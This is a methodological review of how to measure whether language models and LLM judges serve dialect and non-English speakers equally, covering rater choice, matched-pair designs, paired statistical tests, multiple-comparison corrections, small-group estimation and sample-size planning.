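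Sharing a racial background with the speakers did not guarantee understanding. About a quarter of the court reporters were Black. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, they paraphrased better than their colleagues but transcribed no more accurately. Jones and colleagues report that Black reporters often said they "don't speak like that". One white reporter correctly interpreted every stressed "been", which places an event in the distant past. In a separate test of seven lawyers, three of whom spoke AAE, the Black lawyers scored much higher than the others, but the sample is too small for a firm conclusion. Researchers who recruit annotators would do better to test them on paraphrasing than to rely on their race.

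### Model judges rating responses

Models also judge some kinds of text less accurately than others. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested how well 17 reward models predicted people's preferences between texts. Their accuracy was 4 percentage points lower on average when the texts were in African American English (AAE), and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven model judges a right and a wrong answer to each exam question and told them to ignore the answers' language. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. When only one answer was in English, most judges favoured it if the question was also in English.

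Judges might prefer English just because it is more predictable to them. Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that predictability explained only part of the preference, and that the unexplained part was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. But their measure of predictability was noisy because GPT-4.1 first had to rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style, so a better measure might explain more.

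A judge's bias towards standard English in responses needn't affect a comparison of users, since chatbots mostly reply in standard English whoever is asking. But when a response mirrors the user's style, as responses did in the tests of fluency, the judge might mark it down for resembling the request.

The evidence that judges rank systems differently in related languages is weaker than it first appears. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, using the same settings in each language, and had GPT-5 mini judge them. They report that the models' rankings for grammar and fluency were similar across the languages, but those for coherence were almost unrelated. Yet the average coherence scores they publish put the models in nearly the same order in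 all three languages.

Another of their measures, which is closer to understanding, does show a clear change. The judge tried to work out the settings behind each conversation, such as the type of problem the customer had. It did this best in Estonian for GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, in Finnish for Llama 3.3's and in Hungarian for Claude Sonnet 4's. The judge may have read the three languages differently, or the models may have followed their instructions better in some languages than in others.

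The instructions given to a judge can also affect scores differently across languages. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected over a million scores from four judges in 27 languages, mostly for texts written by people. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised one judge's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered another's by 0.32. For translations into widely used languages, instructions that produced higher scores from one judge tended to do so from the others (a moderate correlation of 0.46). For the languages with the fewest resources, this pattern almost disappeared (0.04). A prompt that works well for judging English may therefore introduce errors in other languages.

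### Model judges rating writers

Other studies ask models to judge the writer. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) used emails by learners of Japanese and versions of the same emails that native speakers had rewritten. Each of 1,536 native speakers read one email and rated its writer on a five-point scale. They rated the learners 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 lower for status (such as intelligence and competence) and 0.49 lower for solidarity (such as warmth and trustworthiness).

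All six models tested also gave the learners lower ratings on all three measures. GPT-5.4's gaps were close to the human gaps for fluency (0.95) and status (0.62). The models rarely mentioned competence when explaining their ratings, so a judge's explanations would not have revealed that it rated the learners' abilities lower.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They used 2,019 of the AAE and SAE pairs that Harvey and colleagues criticised for differing in formality and swearing. The models generally gave the AAE tweets worse ratings, and the difference was usually larger when they rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. Naming the dialects in side-by-side comparisons further increased the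 bias in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini.

The flaws in the pairs could explain some of the difference in ratings, since a tweet with more swearing may deserve a higher rudeness score. They can't easily explain why the difference grew, because the tweets were the same in both conditions. Placing two texts together may simply exaggerate any difference between them, fair or unfair. Either way, a researcher scoring a matched pair should show the judge one version at a time.

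Attempts to remove this bias had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the rating it had given the SAE version. When the model rated tweets separately, the bias shrank for about half the traits and grew for others. The results for side-by-side ratings were also inconsistent. Telling the models to be fair often helped, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run.

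A judge's low opinion of the writer could lead it to misjudge the response, though the two are different problems. The traits with the largest gaps in separate ratings included articulation and incoherence. A judge that finds a writer incoherent may decide that the request was unclear.

None of these studies tested whether the dialect of a request changes a judge's verdict on the same response. Researchers could show a judge the same response twice, once with the SAE request and once with the AAE request. If both requests mean the same thing and the verdict changes more often than it does on repeated runs of identical text, the judge is adding to the gap.

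### Hiding the original wording

With a matched pair of requests, researchers can show the judge the Standard American English (SAE) version alongside both responses. The user's dialect then can't influence the verdict unless a response repeats the user's words.

This works only if the two requests mean the same thing. If the rewrite changed the meaning, as when "She is studying" becomes "She be studying", a judge who sees only the original will count a correct reading of the rewrite as a misunderstanding.

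Hiding a request's original wording from judges can also hide a real misunderstanding. Conversation logs contain no standard version of each request, so someone has to translate it. If the translator turns "this jacket machine washable?" into "show me machine-washable jackets", a judge who sees only the translation will think links to other jackets are the right response. At least one person who knows the dialect should therefore compare the response with the original request.

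### Fixed answers and known intents

A test can avoid judges by checking actions with code, as WorkBench does, or by offering a fixed set of answers. Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, used fixed answers to compare 3,471 conversations in standard Arabic with versions in the dialects of 13 countries. Native speakers revised GPT-written drafts and translated them into their own dialects. The model had to pick the one culturally appropriate reply out of three:

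| | Standard Arabic | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2% | 93.9% |
| SILMA-9B | 78.3% | 71.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% | 60.9% |

The two large models had almost no gap, while the two small ones lost over 6 points. No judge's opinion of the dialect could have affected these scores, but people wrote the answer options, and reviewers noticed that some correct ones were longer or began with a telltale phrase. The annotators then rewrote the options to match in length and style. The test measures cultural knowledge as well as understanding, and its format doesn't suit requests with many good answers.

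For open-ended requests, researchers can tell the judge what the user wanted, such as "to know whether this jacket can go in a washing machine". The judge then doesn't have to interpret the dialect, and it applies the same standard to both versions of a matched pair. But most logs don't record the user's intent, and the judge may still favour a fluent response over a clumsy one that meets the request. This method also doesn't help when a model checks whether a rewrite kept the original intent, as in the email study.

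### Raters who know the dialect

Using raters from each group can introduce a new error if AAE speakers score only the AAE requests and other people score only the SAE ones. If one set of raters is stricter, the difference in scores will look like a gap in the model's understanding. A better design has people who know both varieties score both, with each person seeing only one version of any request.

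Native speakers also disagree with each other. When three Estonians rated 100 of Chung and Freienthal's conversations, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.385 for coherence and 0.321 for fluency. Using several raters per request is therefore safer than using one.

### Testing the judge in each group

Researchers can test a judge with little effort by giving it responses with known faults. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damaged good answers, for example by deleting sentences or changing numbers, then asked a small Qwen model which version was better. The model chose the original 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili. These figures are rough because the test used only ten original answers per language.

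A test of understanding could use the same idea. For each request, researchers would write one response that fits and one that answers a plausible misreading, such as a list of other jackets. The share of fitting responses the judge accepts estimates its sensitivity, and the share of misreadings it rejects estimates its specificity. Invented misreadings are probably easier to spot than real ones, so people would still need to check some of the judge's verdicts on real responses.

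Chung and Freienthal suggest having experts check about 100 items in each language. That is enough to reveal a very poor judge. But if a system understands 90% of requests, a random 100 will contain only about ten misunderstandings, which is too few to estimate specificity well. Researchers can check more of the responses that the judge rejected, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling.

They should then report the results for each group, because an overall figure can hide a small group's results. In the first example, the judge is correct on 94.5% of A's requests and 85.5% of B's.

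Even agreement by group can mislead, because it doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 0% specificity for B would also be right about 85.5% of B's requests. It would accept every misunderstanding, so B's observed rate would be 95.5%, 9 points above A's instead of 9 points below. To tell these two judges apart, a study has to report how many good responses the judge rejected and how many misunderstandings it accepted.

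## Error bars, small groups and many comparisons

Chance affects every measured gap, and its size depends on the design of the test as well as on the number of requests. Suppose a researcher gives a system 400 requests, each in SAE and in a dialect:

| | Understood in dialect | Misunderstood in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Understood in SAE | 348 | 20 |
| Misunderstood in SAE | 8 | 24 |

The system understands 92% of the SAE versions and 89% of the dialect versions, a gap of 3 points. If the researcher treats the two sets of 400 as unrelated samples, p is about 0.15, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 15% of the time if dialect made no difference. That calculation allows for the chance that one set contains harder requests, which is impossible here because both sets contain the same requests.

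A paired analysis removes this source of noise by subtracting the covariance, which measures how far the two versions succeed and fail together:

variance of the difference = variance(SAE) + variance(dialect) − 2 × covariance

In the example, the variance of the difference is 0.0736 + 0.0979 − 2 × 0.0512 = 0.0691, compared with 0.1715 without the last term. Pairing therefore gives the same precision as about two and a half times as many unpaired requests.

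### The McNemar test and the bootstrap

The exact McNemar test uses only the 28 requests on which the two versions disagree. If dialect made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that 28 tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 8:

p = 2 × Σ C(28, i) × (1/2)²⁸, summed from i = 0 to 8, ≈ 0.036

C(28, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 28.

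This test is rather cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false alarm rate at the 5% level for 10 to 100 pairs. The average was only about 2%, so the test also misses more real differences than it needs to. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the p-value. In the example, that lowers p from 0.036 to 0.024. Researchers should choose the version before they see the results, since the choice can decide whether a gap counts as significant.

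The McNemar test needs a yes-or-no outcome for each version. When the outcome is an average over several runs, researchers can use a paired bootstrap instead. They draw 400 requests at random from the original 400, allowing repeats and keeping both versions of each request together, and compute the gap. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval, which in the example runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 points.

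Chen and colleagues used the bootstrap for their two agent benchmarks and the exact McNemar test for questions about emails, where the paired results often differed on only a few questions. With so few differences, the bootstrap can overstate the evidence for an effect. If rewriting 400 questions makes four right answers wrong and no wrong answers right, the bootstrap gives a p-value of about 0.04, but the exact test gives 0.125.

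### When the model's answers vary

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose it understands a request 90% of the time in either of two wordings. If the researcher runs each wording once, the results will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though the wording has no effect. Averaging several runs of each wording reduces this noise.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that noise from a model's varying answers to the same question usually exceeded noise from the choice of questions. On a test of 164 programming questions, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired analysis. Pairing lowered this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowered it to between 2 and 4. These figures come from comparing models, so a study of two wordings would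 need a small pilot to measure how much averaging helps.

Asking each question more times soon brings smaller returns. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which two answers per question instead of one reduce the variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to get steadier scores. Doing so changes the model's behaviour, so the test would no longer describe the system people use.

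Error bars also leave out uncertainty from anything the researcher never varied. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that in two applications where a model acted as the judge, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions.

### Many prompts from few people

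The formulas so far assume that each request provides independent evidence. Ten rewrites of one question don't, because a model that misunderstands one will probably misunderstand others. In Miller's example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, in the bootstrap. In the Rufus audit, the 36 prompts without a verb probably came from at most six questions, so a bootstrap should resample those questions rather than individual prompts.

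Prompts by the same writer are related too. A standard approximation shows how much information they provide:

effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number of prompts per writer, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same writer. If 40 people write 25 prompts each and ρ is 0.1, the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 294 independent ones. If each person writes 250, the 10,000 prompts give only about as much as 386. Recruiting more writers therefore narrows the error bars far more than asking the same writers for more prompts.

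Treating several recordings from one speaker as independent can change a study's conclusions. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalysed a well-known set of speech-recognition results covering 4,282 audio clips from 105 speakers. When they treated the clips as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender had a combined effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. When they averaged each speaker's clips first, that evidence disappeared, although the separate differences by race and gender remained.

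Lin and colleagues' AAE problems came from only 13 speakers. The results can show precisely how models handle those 13 people's rewrites but give little evidence of how the gap varies among millions of other speakers. Statistical corrections for this are unreliable with so few writers.

### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Researchers who compare many groups often report the difference between the best-served and the worst-served. Suppose a system understands exactly 90% of every group's requests, and a researcher tests ten groups with 100 requests each. Each group's measured rate has a standard error of 3 points, so by chance alone the best and worst rates will differ by about 9 points on average. With 40 groups the average difference would be about 13 points, and with ten groups and 1,000 requests each it would be about 3.

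In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found the same upward bias in all six summary measures they examined, including the ratio of best to worst and the variance between groups. This bias can mislead a team deciding what to fix. A model might seem more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age bands only because there are more languages.

For the variance, the correction is simple:

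corrected variance = observed variance between groups − average squared standard error

If the measured rates have a standard deviation of 5 points and each has a standard error of 3, the corrected variance is 25 − 9 = 16, so the true standard deviation is about 4 points. When the corrected variance is negative, researchers set it to zero.

An ordinary bootstrap brings the bias back, because resampling adds a second layer of noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both layers. They simulated 5,000 people divided equally among 100 groups and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true variance:

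| | No correction | One layer subtracted | Both layers subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups have the same true rate | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| True rates range from 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

A corrected variance measures how unequal the groups are overall, but not which groups get worse service.

### Testing many groups at once

Testing each group separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulates an audit of 26 groups. If no group truly differed and the researcher tested each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 74% (1 − 0.95²⁶), assuming independent tests.

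The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of 26 groups would need a p-value below about 0.002. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/26, the next with 0.05/25, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm, which makes them likely to miss real gaps.

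The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. With m tests, the researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

p ≤ rank × 0.05 / m

The researcher then flags that group and every group ranked before it. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) shows that, with large samples, this works for groups that don't overlap, and for overlapping groups when the outcome is yes or no.

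Chen and colleagues made 42 comparisons with their main model, counting the control rewrites, and did not correct for the number. Sixteen had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about two, so most of the 16 are probably more than noise. Applying the corrections to their published p-values shows which are the most secure. Holm's method keeps the losses from indirect and formal phrasing on ToolTalk, and possibly one more, which depends on rounding. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps at least seven:

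- indirect phrasing on all three benchmarks
- formal phrasing on both agent benchmarks
- Indian English on EnronQA and ToolTalk

Three others are too close to the threshold to judge from the rounded figures. The remaining six are no longer significant, including all three losses for Singapore English. The result also depends on which comparisons the procedure covers. Without the 12 control comparisons, nine of the losses would remain significant. A study should therefore state its main comparisons in advance.

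### Groups with fewer than 25 people

Combining traits quickly produces small groups. In an example from Herlihy and colleagues, 620 of 5,000 diabetes patients were women over 80, but only 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Splitting the patients by race, age and gender gave 32 groups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 people. Researchers often drop such groups or merge them into "other", which can hide the people who get the worst service.

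Herlihy and colleagues instead use structured regression, which estimates each group's rate as a sum:

estimated rate = baseline + race term + age term + gender term + term for that exact combination

They can also add other information about the group, such as its members' average number of hospital visits. They choose the terms that minimize:

Σ (estimated rate − observed rate)² / sampling variance + λ × Σ |term|

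The first part keeps the estimates close to the data and gives large groups more weight. The second penalises every term, so a term stays near zero unless it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty. Each group keeps its observed rate when λ is zero, and all groups get the same rate when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose a value in between by testing how well the model predicts held-out data.

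This made the estimates for groups of 25 or fewer much more accurate on average, but narrowed the confidence intervals by at most about 20%. Two simpler methods that pull each group towards the average did about as well. One of them, empirical Bayes, shows how the pull depends on group size:

estimated rate = average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (observed rate − average)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true rates and σ is the standard error of this group's rate. Suppose the average is 90%, τ is 5 points, and the system understood 70% of one group's requests. If the group sent 20 requests, σ is about 6.7 points and the estimate is 83%. If it sent 500, σ is about 1.3 points and the estimate is 71%.

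These methods assume that a small group resembles other groups unless its own data show otherwise. Structured regression draws mainly on groups that share a trait, so it would estimate the rate for older AAE speakers partly from younger AAE speakers and older SAE speakers. That usually improves accuracy, but it can hide a problem specific to one combination of traits. If the system understands only 70% of the small group's requests, the estimate of 83% is much too high. Researchers should therefore report the observed rate and the number of requests next to the estimate.

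### No significant gap is not the same as no gap

A test's power is its chance of detecting a gap of a given size if that gap exists, and it is often low when groups are small. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) examines a content-moderation system that wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items whose language it couldn't identify, compared with 4 of 46 safe items in English. The 8-point gap was not significant, but the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a gap that size. The gap would have to be roughly 36 to 41 points for the power to reach 80%.

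*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such a group "unresolved" and looking for other kinds of evidence where researchers suspect harm. For a chatbot, speakers of the dialect could read the failed conversations and say what went wrong.

To support a claim that two groups get equal service, researchers need an equivalence test. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. The researcher first decides how large a gap would matter, say 2 points in either direction. One test checks whether the data rule out a gap of 2 points or more against the first group, and the other does the same for the second group. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −2 and +2 gives the same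 answer.

Suppose 400 matched pairs produce six disagreements in each direction. The gap is zero and the 90% interval is about ±1.4 points, so the two versions pass. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found a gap of 0.0 for Black South African English on ToolTalk, with p = 1.0, but the 95% interval ran from −7.3 to +7.3. The 90% interval would be about ±6, so the test can't rule out a loss of 5 points.

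Setting a limit on the acceptable gap between groups is a judgement about harm. For a group that sends a million requests a month, a gap of 2 percentage points means 20,000 extra misunderstandings each month. A company could easily pass the test by setting the limit at 10 percentage points, so it should publish the limit and its reasons before testing, preferably after consulting the people affected.

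### Points, ratios and easy tests

A very easy test leaves little room for a gap. Suppose a dialect always halves the odds of understanding, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The measured gap still depends on how hard the requests are:

| Understood in SAE | Understood in dialect | Gap in points | Failure rate in dialect ÷ in SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96.1% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
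| 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 | 1.3 |

When success rates are near 100%, the gap between groups is close to zero in percentage points, even though the ratio of their failure rates is at its highest. Adding easy requests would give a more precise estimate of this small gap, but harder requests are needed to measure how large it becomes on difficult work.

The gap between two failure rates and their ratio can therefore rank systems differently. In Chen and colleagues' study, indirect phrasing raised the failure rate from 47.6% to 70.1% on ToolTalk and from 9.3% to 20.0% on WorkBench. The gap is larger on ToolTalk (22.4 points against 10.7), but the ratio is larger on WorkBench (2.2 against 1.5). The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If an upgrade cuts one group's failure rate from 20% to 2% and another's from 30% to 4%, the gap falls from 10 points to 2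 while the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.

The gap in percentage points shows how many more requests fail, so it is the better guide to total harm. The ratio shows how unevenly the remaining failures are split between the groups, but it is unstable when failures are rare, since two more failures can double it. Publishing both groups' failure rates lets readers calculate either measure.

### How many requests a test needs

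For a paired test with an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level, Miller's formula becomes:

number of requests = 7.85 × variance of the paired difference / gap²

The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², where 1.960 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.842 to 80% power. When each version is run once, the variance is the share of requests on which the versions disagree, minus the squared gap.

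Suppose a team treats the 400 requests at the start of this section as a pilot and wants to detect a 3-point gap. The versions had different outcomes on 7% of requests, so the variance is 0.07 − 0.03² = 0.0691, and the team needs 7.85 × 0.0691 / 0.03² ≈ 603 requests. With 400, it would have about a 60% chance of detecting the gap.

The number of requests needed depends heavily on the disagreement rate. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, a paper on medical tests, gives the usual limits for this rate. It can't be lower than the gap between the two success rates, and it reaches the upper limit when the two results are unrelated. For success rates of 92% and 89%, the limits are 3% and about 17%, which would require 254 and 1,496 requests respectively.

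The team then has to adjust the figure for its actual design. Suppose that two thirds of the variance comes from the model's varying answers, and the team runs every version four times. Each speaker rewrites ten requests, with a correlation of 0.05 between the results. Reviewers reject 23% of the rewrites, the share that Ziems and colleagues lost for Indian English. Finally, the team tests four dialects and uses the Bonferroni correction:

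| Adjustment | Calculation | Requests per dialect |
|---|---|---|
| One run, independent rewrites | | 603 |
| Four runs of each version | 603 × (1/3 + 2/3 ÷ 4) | 302 |
| Ten rewrites per speaker | 302 × (1 + 9 × 0.05) | 438 |
| 23% of rewrites rejected | 438 / 0.77 | 569 |
| Four dialects tested | 569 × 1.42 | 808 |

The team should therefore commission about 810 rewrites in each dialect, from about 81 speakers. The extra runs are worthwhile because without them the team would need twice as many rewrites and speakers. To detect a gap of 1.5 points instead of 3, it would need about four times as many of both.
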